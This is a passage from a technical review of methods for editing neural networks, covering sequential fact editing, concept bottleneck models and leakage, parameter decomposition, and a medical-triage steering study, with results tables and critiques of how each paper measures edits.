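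LoRA corrected 34 to 68 per cent of earlier mistakes on these images, depending on the model. BalancEdit, which stores edits in a separate memory and applies them only to similar inputs, corrected 22 to 31 per cent. MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change, corrected at most 10 per cent.

Corrections can also carry over when they should not. In one case, BalancEdit was used to edit a model to recognise consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) on a patient's first scan. Three months later, the patient's lungs were clear. The unedited model had reported this correctly, but the edited model reported consolidation again. Across all methods and the four medical models, edits introduced errors on 28 to 55 per cent of follow-up scans.

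### Unrelated facts that change

The worst losses in Zhu and colleagues' tests were on other questions about the same image. LoRA fixed at least 94 per cent of the targeted mistakes in three of the four medical models and 58 per cent in the fourth, but the models edited with it kept only 3 to 11 per cent of their previously correct answers to these other questions. Models edited with BalancEdit kept 55 to 77 per cent, and the method fixed 60 to 72 per cent of the targeted mistakes.

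One reason may be that these models represent very different scans in similar ways. The average cosine between the scans' representations was about 0.8, the same as between the two keys in the leakage example. LoRA does not use the rank-one formula, but any edit is hard to confine to its target when representations are this similar. When the researchers corrected one model only on brain and lung images, LoRA also moved the average representations of abdomen and heart images, while BalancEdit moved almost only those of brain and lung images.

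Jeong and colleagues compared methods for editing encyclopaedic facts after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. General ability is the average score on five tests covering mathematics, knowledge, open questions, sentiment and translation. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
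| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9 | 18.8 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

LocFT-BF fine-tunes part of one layer on all the edits together. The edited model learned nearly every new fact but also changed nearly every unrelated answer. KLOD trains the same weights but stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens and in the model's predictions within the prompt. Removing the penalty on the other tokens reduced locality from 44.8 to 9.2 per cent.

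Better locality came with lower generality. When Jeong and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.85 to almost 1, generality rose from 47.4 to 62.4 per cent but locality fell to 19.5 per cent. Even with the threshold at 0.85, KLOD changed more than half of the unrelated answers. It did much better on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, where locality was 86.5 per cent.

Jeong and colleagues also checked whether new answers were spreading to unrelated prompts. With a version of KLOD that had neither penalty, 98 per cent of answers to unrelated CounterFact prompts changed. On 19 per cent of all the unrelated prompts, the model switched to the new answer from the edit paired with that prompt, and on 79 per cent it switched to something else. The check compares each prompt with only one of the 3,000 edits, so some of the 79 per cent could be answers that spread from the other 2,999, and direct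 spreading may account for more than the 19 per cent measured.

### Collapse after many edits

Early editing studies often restored the original weights after each test. In practice, corrections accumulate over time, which researchers call sequential editing. Reports of serious damage from it appeared in 2024. According to Jeong and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues found gradual and catastrophic forgetting, and Gu and colleagues found that editing harmed reasoning and question answering. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* that Gupta and colleagues also traced failures of ROME to its use of two different versions of the key.

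The leakage example shows how one edit can undo another. Suppose a block returns 0 for both keys, and C is still the identity. An edit changes the value for (1, 0) to 10, which also raises the value for (0.8, 0.6) to 8. A second edit sets the value for (0.8, 0.6) back to 0. 80% of this −8 change leaks back to the first key, lowering its value from 10 to 3.6. Weights that satisfy both facts exist, but an editing method that uses only the latest fact does not find them.

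Liu and colleagues derive an update that takes account of every earlier edit. If old and new facts have equal weight, it simplifies to

new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

where W contains the weights after the previous edits, v is the value wanted for the new key k, and A adds up kkᵀ over the protected keys and all edited keys, including the new one. For a single layer with fixed keys and values, the result after each edit is the same as solving for all the facts at once.

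They also calculate an upper limit on the size of the weights. If an editor ignores earlier edits, this limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, the limit grows with the logarithm of that number. With the new update, the limit is constant. These results assume that the keys and the requested changes stay below a fixed size, which may not hold once a model has begun to collapse.

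In experiments, methods that ignored earlier edits usually failed within a few hundred edits, while those that protected earlier keys lasted for thousands. In a version of MEMIT that protected earlier keys, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, and sentiment classification accuracy fell at the same time. With a new update, Qwen3-8B had learned 98.8 per cent of CounterFact edits after 1,000 and 91.3 per cent after 10,000. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent.

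This model did not collapse, but the edits damaged unrelated facts. Locality had fallen to 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits and to 8.8 per cent after 10,000. A good score on a general test is therefore poor evidence that an editor has left other facts unchanged.

Xu and colleagues' method, MOSE, controls the size of the weights differently. It multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the block's outputs without changing their lengths. This preserves the overall size of W and its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that W stretches a vector (excluding directions it maps to zero). After 4,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, reliability was 98.9 per cent and locality was 89.7 per cent.

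Stable weights cannot fully explain that result, because multiplying W by −1 also preserves its size and condition number but reverses every output of the block. MOSE chooses R by minimising errors on both new and old facts, which may explain much of its high locality.

### How many edits current methods survive

By 2026, several methods could make thousands of edits without collapse, but how many depends on the test and on where the method stores the edits.

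| Method | How it applies edits | Edits and test | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with the update by Liu and colleagues | In the weights, one at a time | 10,000 CounterFact, Qwen3-8B | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |
| MEMIT with the update by Liu and colleagues | In the weights, one at a time | 10,000 ZsRE, Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 |
| MOSE | In the weights, one at a time | 4,000 CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 98.9 | 98.6 | 89.7 |
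| KLOD | In the weights, all together | 3,000 ZsRE, Llama 3 8B | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 |

Jeong and colleagues tested KLOD on up to 150,000 ZsRE edits, at which point reliability was still around 90 per cent and locality around 60 per cent. They describe the edits as sequential, but the training procedure goes through the full set repeatedly in random order. The test therefore shows how many facts an editor can store, but not what happens when one more fact is added after all the others are in place.

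Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still gave 95.2 per cent of the new answers after 4,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit. In those by Jeong and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version gave 88 per cent after 1,000 edits and none after 3,000. Settings may explain part of the gap. Jeong and colleagues set a limit on the size of each new value that was more than five times looser for Qwen than for Llama, on which AlphaEdit did much better.

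External memories keep working after more edits than weight changes do. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) leaves the model's weights frozen and stores a key and a value for each edit. When a prompt arrives, the program finds the stored key with the most similar direction. If the cosine is above a threshold, it adds that key's value to one layer's output. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. After 50,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, reliability, generality and locality were all above 89 per cent. AlphaEdit's combined score on the same test fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000.

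Such a memory resembles the overlay that Daly and colleagues built for edited rules, since the old fact stays in the network and returns if someone removes the memory. Its locality depends on detecting when an edit applies. GRACE, an earlier memory, rarely applies an edit beyond its original wording. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, Fang and colleagues measured GRACE's reliability at 0.99 and its locality at 1.00, but its generality at 0.05.

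### Testing with free generation

Many editing studies use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's opening tokens and checks only whether it predicts the next one. If the new answer is "Notre Dame", the tester supplies "Notre" even if the model would have started with another word, and the model gets half the score for predicting "Dame". In free generation, the model has to write the whole answer itself.

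Jeong and colleagues repeated their CounterFact test this way on 500 of the 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit's reliability was 66.6 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent under teacher forcing on the full set, and its generality was 52.2 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent. KLOD's scores barely changed, at 99.6 per cent for reliability and 48.0 per cent for generality.

KLOD's result is less reassuring than it looks because only 40 of the 3,000 CounterFact answers are longer than one token, and teacher forcing supplies part of the answer only for those. AlphaEdit's lower score probably has another cause, such as text the model added after the new answer, since the test required an exact match up to the first full stop or line break. Free generation could lower scores more on ZsRE, where 77 per cent of the answers have more than one token, but Jeong and colleagues ran the test only on CounterFact.

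Zhu and colleagues used free generation throughout, and GRACE fixed 33 to 54 per cent of the targeted mistakes. In Fang and colleagues' main comparison, its reliability on ZsRE was at least 99 per cent for three of the four models. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so free generation may explain only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yang and colleagues that also found much lower scores under realistic conditions.

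Teacher forcing can also mislead researchers about what a model does before an edit. Hakimi and colleagues used it to find 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B seemed to reproduce from its training text. Only 634 passed a second check, in which the model had to continue from the opening alone. That check also required a closer match, so removing teacher forcing does not explain the whole drop.

### Choosing what to edit by interpretation

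If much of the damage comes from changing weights that other facts depend on, interpreting neurons or features to choose which to edit might reduce it. Hakimi and colleagues select neurons whose output vectors strongly affect the unwanted word, and change what those neurons write instead of switching them off. After at most five changes per passage, OLMo-7B could still reproduce 24.5 per cent of the passages in at least one of 21 attempts, compared with 32.0 per cent with REVS, an earlier method that also selects and edits neurons. These figures measure how well the edits suppress text, and both methods rely on interpretation, so the comparison does not show whether interpretation limits side effects.

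In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test the idea more directly on facts. Their four-step method uses transcoders and attribution graphs (described in the section on replacement models).

1. They draw the graph for the old answer and keep its most influential features.
2. From these they select the features that are active at the subject's last token.
3. They train new output directions for the selected features, so that the model gives the new answer.
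4. For each later prompt, they draw another graph and compare its selected features with the stored ones. If the overlap is large enough, they add the difference between the new and old directions to the model's activations.

The overlap between two sets is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, and the threshold is 0.25. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, SCAN scored 100 per cent for reliability, 98.3 for generality and 93.0 for locality, while AlphaEdit scored 91.9, 25.9 and 74.5. SCAN also preserved the models' general abilities after 3,000 edits, whereas with MEMIT they fell almost to zero after 2,000.

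SCAN never changes the model's own weights, so these results do not show that interpretation makes weight edits safer. The comparison with AlphaEdit also does not separate the effect of which features SCAN selects from the effect of applying an edit only to matching prompts. GRACE, which also leaves the weights frozen, achieved almost 100 per cent locality without interpreting features.

Interpretation may have helped SCAN more with recognising rewordings, where GRACE's generality was below 1 per cent. When the researchers compared all the features in the graphs for Qwen3-8B, the overlap was 0.26 with a reworded prompt and 0.30 with an unrelated one, so this comparison did not distinguish rewordings from unrelated prompts. When they used only the features at the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.59 with the reworded prompt and 0.16 with the unrelated one.

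But matching on the subject could also apply an edit to other questions about that subject. CounterFact would not reveal this because its locality prompts are about different subjects. The failures on M3Bench's questions about the same image suggest that this possibility is worth testing. Researchers could find out what the interpretation contributes by keeping SCAN's matching step and training new directions for randomly chosen features instead of the selected ones. *SCAN* reports no such comparison.

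## Explanations that are part of the network's own computation

In SCAN, as in most of the methods so far, the explanation is separate from the network, so someone has to translate each edit into a change to the network. Two designs avoid this step because the network computes with the explanation itself. A concept bottleneck model learns to compute its answer from a list of named concepts, so editing a concept's value changes an activation. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices of an existing network into parts with readable functions, so editing a part changes the weights. In both designs, an edit always changes the network's computation, but the answer may still not change in the way the label suggests.

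### Correcting one concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted standard image networks by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match labels that people had given the images. The network then works in two steps:

concept values ĉ = g(image)

answer = f(ĉ)

In their main example, g estimates ten findings on a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f converts them into an arthritis grade from 0 to 3.

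Suppose that f is

grade = 1.5 × narrowing + 1 × spurs

and that g returns 0.4 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs, which gives a grade of 1.5. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The program runs f again and gets 0.6. Anyone who knows f can work out this change beforehand, and the value for narrowing stays the same. The weights of g have not changed, so the model will probably make the same mistake on a similar X-ray.

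Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing g's values with the ones radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Corrections also helped a model that identifies 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, although a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The bird results are optimistic because Koh and colleagues assumed that people never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

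Good accuracy did not guarantee that corrections would work. In normal use f receives g's imperfect values, and each correction replaces one of these with the true value. The X-ray model whose f had learned only from true values did slightly worse without corrections than models whose f had learned from g's values, but better once the researchers had corrected all ten findings. Replacing f with a weighted sum made corrections less effective despite similar accuracy beforehand, and the researchers could not explain why. In one model, trained to prioritise predicting the grade far above predicting the concepts, corrections slightly increased the error.

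### Leakage

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that a concept's predicted value can encode more than the probability that the concept is present, which researchers call leakage, and that f can learn to use the extra information.

For example, g might give "spurs" a value of 0.4 when there is no spur, 0.6 for a spur in a mild case and 0.8 for one in a moderate case. If f computes 5 × spurs − 2, it returns the correct grades of 0, 1 and 2. With a cut-off of 0.5, g also identifies every spur correctly. But if a radiologist confirms the spur in the mild case and sets its value to 1, the grade rises from 1 to 3, the most severe, even though g had already identified the spur.

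Here the value for spurs leaks information about the answer. It could also leak information about another concept, such as narrowing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats the two cases separately.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model with the best predictor that uses only the true concepts:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

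If the best predictor reaches 80 per cent and the model reaches 88, Λ is 8 points, and the model must be using information that the true concepts don't contain. A Λ of zero does not rule out leakage, because a model can leak information and still score below the best predictor.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the usual training objective, which requires each concept to be recoverable from its own component of the layer but lets that component contain other information too. The paper proposes penalising the extra information. With a similar penalty in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

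### Side channels

Preventing leakage can make a model less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete, since the model then needs information that no concept covers. Many developers supply this information through a side channel z that bypasses the concepts:

answer = f(ĉ, z)

Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel prevents clean edits because it may carry information about the same concepts. Suppose the grade is spurs + z, where z is the side channel's output. If g finds a spur and z also reflects it, setting spurs to 0 removes only part of the spur's influence. An edit can also change the grade too much. If g misses a spur in a knee of grade 2, z may have learned to compensate by supplying the full 2, in which case correcting spurs from 0 to 1 raises the grade to 3.

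Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of a correction as

harm = average loss after the correction − average loss before it

Earlier work had proposed two conditions under which leakage would be harmless. The side channel should contain everything relevant that the concepts leave out, and information about each concept should stay in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues proved that correcting the concepts can still do arbitrarily large harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as desired. The proof uses squared error, which has no upper limit, and does not show that large harm is common. In experiments, harm tended to be greater when the list of concepts was less complete.

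In practice people correct only a few concepts, which can make the prediction worse even without leakage or a side channel. Suppose the grade is narrowing + spurs and both true values are 1. If g returns 1.5 for narrowing and 0.5 for spurs, the errors cancel and the grade of 2 is right. Correcting only narrowing lowers the grade to 1.5.

Verghese and colleagues found that training a model to perform well when every concept is corrected reduced the harm from complete corrections, but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. They therefore added a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. Using both objectives made harmful partial corrections much rarer and less severe, and maintained accuracy on concepts and answers.

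### A language model trained on edits

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights that writes by filling in masked tokens. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, which cover tone as well as subject matter. Just before the model scores the possible tokens, a concept module rewrites the final activation as

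h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept contributes a learned direction scaled by its activation, much like a feature in a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is fitted to a network that has already been trained, whereas Steerling-8B was trained with this module in place. The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and the unnamed ones emerge during training.

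The scores are a linear function of h, so each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. If "sports" has an activation of 0.5 and its direction adds 4 to the score of "goal" per unit of activation, the concept contributes 2, and setting its activation to 0 in the module lowers that score by exactly 2.

The unnamed concepts and the remainder are both side channels. After the second stage of training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions, so the named concepts alone accounted for less. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because the model performed too poorly without it, although removing it would have raised the figure to 100 per cent. They also penalised overlap between the named concepts and the side channels. Their measure of overlap fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage, then rose to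 2.863 when they trained the model to follow instructions. The measure detects only linear overlap, so the true overlap could be greater.

The exact arithmetic also doesn't cover their steering method, which adds a concept's direction to the residual stream at a chosen layer and every later layer. The remaining layers can therefore transform the edit before it reaches the module.

They tested steering on 72 random concepts and scored the texts much as in *AxBench*, but only for the concept's presence and for quality, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is again a harmonic mean. The short runs in the table are two versions of a brief second stage that differ only in whether they include steering practice.

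| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the first stage | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the first stage | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After a short run without practice | Steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| After a short run with practice | Steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After the full second stage, with practice | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

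After the first stage, steering introduced the concept more strongly than prompting but damaged the text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, no matter how strongly the researchers added their directions. This resembles the gap between what activates an autoencoder's feature and what the feature does, because Steerling-8B also uses separate weights to detect a concept and to write it. Madsen and colleagues blame the training, which had never included an added concept direction. They argue that an edit is a valid test of an explanation only if training has prepared the model for that kind of edit.

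In the practice phases, they added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept and trained the model on two extra objectives. One rewards the module for activating the concept:

−log(activation of the concept)

The other rewards the model for giving probability to words that are typical of it:

−log(total probability of the typical words)

The model also continued ordinary training on filling in masked tokens, to keep its text coherent. It made four passes over about 400 million training tokens.

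The two short runs isolate the effect of this practice. It raised the overall score from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the quality of the text. Scores on five general tests changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The full second stage scored 1.148 overall, lower than the short run with practice and just below what prompting had achieved after the first stage. It used a different mixture of text and continued ordinary training long after the practice ended, which may have weakened the effect.

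Because the scores are linear, turning a concept down by subtracting its direction lowers the scores of words that point the same way but also raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract a concept's contribution only from the scores of words that it would otherwise promote.

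The model was still useful with the concepts built in. After the second stage, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven general tests, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 per cent for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Developers can also add a bottleneck to a finished network, as Kulkarni and colleagues did for concepts that their autoencoder lacked. They first removed the features with the lowest combined scores for label fit and steering, then trained the new units partly for steerability. The resulting features steered 14.5 per cent better on average than those of ordinary autoencoders.

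### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition needs neither concept labels nor a second model like the ones that Gao and colleagues connected with bridges. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) at the AI company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

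Every part is a rank-one matrix, as is the change that ROME makes to a network. For an input x, a part computes the number v·x and outputs that number times u. Δ is the difference between W and the sum of the parts, and training keeps it small. The parts and Δ add up exactly to W, so anyone who changes a part also knows the new W.

A matrix can be split in more than one way into parts that sum to it exactly. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers, a and b, could consist of one part that copies a and another that copies b. It could also consist of one part that adds (a + b)/2 to both outputs and another that adds (a − b)/2 to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both pairs sum to the same matrix, but removing one part has a different effect in each.

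VPD chooses between such options by favouring parts that are rarely needed. A second network estimates the importance of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down while requiring the original network to give nearly the same output without the unimportant parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They divided its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, 205 parts mattered at any one token. When the model ran with only the parts marked as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The important parts therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but omit much of what it learned later.

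### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

VPD treats parts as unneeded only if the output survives whether we remove all of them or only some. Suppose that one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would mark both as unneeded. But removing either alone changes the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

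The stricter test also rules out false explanations. Someone could invent a separate part for each text in the training data that gives the right output for that text, then add one more part to make the sum equal W. Keeping only the part for a given text would reproduce the network's output on that text, but the collection would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. It would fail the stricter test, because leaving some of the other parts in place would interfere with the output.

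For an editor, the requirement means an account of one behaviour should stay correct when parts needed for other behaviours are present. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a factor between its importance and 1. Some of these factors are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the combination that damages the output most.

The published decomposition only partly passes this test, because some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts have a very large effect on the output. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83, meaning that the probabilities of the original model's predictions had fallen by a factor of about 2.3 on (geometric) average. The divergence rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320.

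Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but don't think it should be complete, because a search can combine tiny, accidental effects of many parts into a large one. They suggest asking whether the decomposition withstands the edits people are likely to make. This is reasonable for someone planning a particular edit, but it doesn't establish how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole network.

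In one test, the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547 as the continuation of "< u , v". The researchers traced the parts behind this prediction and removed two of them from the model. The probability fell to 0.158 without the first, 0.243 without the second, and 0.046 without both. Other closing symbols, such as ")", became more likely, which suggests that the two parts help the model choose the right kind of bracket. However, the simplified circuit that highlighted them had only 14 parts, and it failed to predict ">" when an adversarial search chose which of the other parts to leave in.

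### Redirecting one part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a part to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", without changing how it treats colons in other contexts. Replacing ":" everywhere would not do this, since a colon can also introduce a list.

They found six parts in one feed-forward matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon and rarely elsewhere. They chose one of these and replaced its output vector u with a vector along d, the direction (scaled to length 1) that the model's output matrix uses for the token "o":

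new W = W − (u + α × d)vᵀ

This replaces uvᵀ with −α × dvᵀ. The minus sign is needed because v·x is negative when an emoticon begins. If α is 3 and v·x is −2, the new part adds 6 × d to the residual stream, which makes "o" more likely. The explanation predicts this increase wherever an emoticon begins and little change anywhere else.

The probability of "o" after the first character of an emoticon rose as intended, but other predictions changed too. The researchers measured these side effects with KL divergence on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text from the whole dataset where the part was not important. For comparison, they trained LoRA weights to produce "o" while disturbing the neighbouring tokens as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA balanced the intended change against side effects better than the edit did on neighbouring tokens, but not on the wider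 dataset. With 947 examples, it did better on both.

The decomposition was still useful for the LoRA edit, because the researchers chose LoRA's training examples by looking for tokens where the same part was important. This helped identify where the behaviour should change, and training then found a better change than the researchers' own edit. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their edit as the first technique they tried, and suggest that the layer between the edited matrix and the output may have caused some of the side effects. They also say they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted only to emoticons.

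Another possible cause is how VPD trains its parts. A part counts as unneeded if shrinking or removing it leaves the output about the same, but its v·x can still be nonzero. If v·x is 0.5 at some unrelated token, the edited part with α = 3 adds −1.5 × d there and makes "o" less likely. The old output vector may have been harmless at that token, but the new one was never tested in training.

### Parameter decomposition in larger models

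In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one or more of its features as targets, and removed the parts that seemed to affect those features most. They then divided the change in the target features by the change in all the other features. The table shows this ratio relative to the ratio from removing the same number of random parts, so 1 means no better than random.

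| Model | Target | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | One feature | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | One feature | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | One feature | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 small | One or more features | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | One or more features | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | One or more features | 0.8 | 11.1 |

VPD's parts were also hard to interpret in the two largest models. A language model was given four texts that activated one part and one text that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. With VPD's parts, it was right 20 per cent of the time for Gemma and 22 per cent for Qwen, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With ASPD's parts, it was right 62 per cent of the time for Gemma and 57 per cent for Qwen.

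These results come from the developers of a competing method. The test also decomposed a single matrix, which may not suit VPD, since Bushnaq and colleagues used it on all of a model's attention and feed-forward matrices together. But the results are still good reason not to assume that the emoticon edit would work in a large model.

Cao and colleagues attribute ASPD's advantage to two changes. ASPD trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output instead of relying on the network's final output, and it switches each part on only when a matching activation feature is active. ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that the parts sum to W and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Editors still remove a part by subtracting it from W, so they may subtract something that W did not contain. Even in the best case, the edits changed the target feature only about 5 per cent as much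 as they changed the others.

In a more specific edit, Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads that help it avoid the repeated name. Cao and colleagues removed a pair of parts from the weights that seemed to direct the attention of one such head. The head's attention to the repeated name fell substantially, as they had predicted. This confirms what the parts do inside the head, but it does not show that the model would choose a different name.

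## Why a predicted change may not appear

An edit can fail to change a network's answers even when the explanation behind it correctly describes what the network represents. An edit can also succeed when the explanation is wrong. A study of medical triage shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart.

### Correcting missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 400 short patient cases and tried four ways of correcting their mistakes. Of these cases, 144 contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 were benign. A physician wrote half the cases, and the other half were anonymised messages from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The models wrote free-text advice, and a program counted a hazard as caught if the advice contained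 a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 hazards (45 per cent), and Steerling-8B, the model with built-in concepts, caught 51 (35 per cent).

The researchers also trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activations, to detect hazards from Qwen's residual stream. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982, so it would score a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen benign case 98.2 per cent of the time. The network therefore seemed to contain the information needed to recognise the hazards, and the researchers tried to make the models act on it.

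- In Steerling-8B, they set 20 hazard-related concepts to values between 0 and 1.
- In Qwen, they trained an SAE on layer 14 and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average value in caught cases, or to twice that value.
- At layer 22 of Qwen, they added a vector pointing from the average activation in missed cases to the average in caught cases.
- At layer 23, where the probe did best, they added a vector calculated in the same way.

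The table shows how many missed hazards each edit fixed and how many caught hazards it lost. The counts for Steerling-8B cover only the physician-written cases.

| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features for hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
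| Qwen: vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept edits did no better than edits to random concepts, and the best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, the opposite of what their labels suggest. The steering vector at layer 23 was more useful. At strength 5, it fixed ten more hazards than it lost, while a random vector lost six more than it fixed. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10. They calculated the steering vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, which favours the vector. The comparison also leaves out benign cases, so it does not show how many false alarms the vector caused.

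The gap between what the probe could read and what Qwen did is smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They subtracted the share of hazards Qwen caught from the probe's AUROC, which is a different quantity. Their program also missed advice in the third person, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a refined version, the measured share of hazards Qwen caught rose from 45 to 73 per cent.

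The probes may also have learned to recognise where a case came from. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the Medicaid messages contained 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that only told the two halves apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes already reached 0.96 at the first layer tested, where the network has done little processing, so vocabulary and writing style may account for much of their success.

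The SAE result is weak evidence about what a good SAE could do. The researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, and about 1,455 features were active at each token. In the comparison of SAEs described earlier, the link between interpretability and steering was clearest in SAEs with about 50 active features per token.

The result is also suspiciously exact. No hazard changed from missed to caught or back, whether the researchers clamped hazard features, doubled their values or clamped random features. They suggest that information bypassed the edited layer through the residual stream, but they edited the stream itself, so this could not happen if the edit covered every token. Later layers could have counteracted the edit, but a programming error that kept it from reaching the network would produce the same result. Checking whether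 next-token probabilities changed at all would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Information that the network does not use

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that later layers use it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the network's score for urgent advice is 3*b*. If *a* is 1 for every hazard and 0 for every benign case, a probe that reads *a* classifies every case correctly, but changing *a* has no effect on the advice.

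Something close to this occurs in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues on a model's moral judgements. A probe could detect from the activations whether a text had a moral framing, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's judgements. The direction the probe read was nearly perpendicular to the one that determined those judgements.

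How a network uses information can also depend on the prompt. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes adding a direction for the category "moral" to the activations of 14 models. When the prompt had the form "[statement] is a matter of", this raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in every model, as the label suggests. When the prompt asked for a judgement instead, the same direction generally made the models' evaluations of both moral and non-moral statements more negative, which the label does not suggest.

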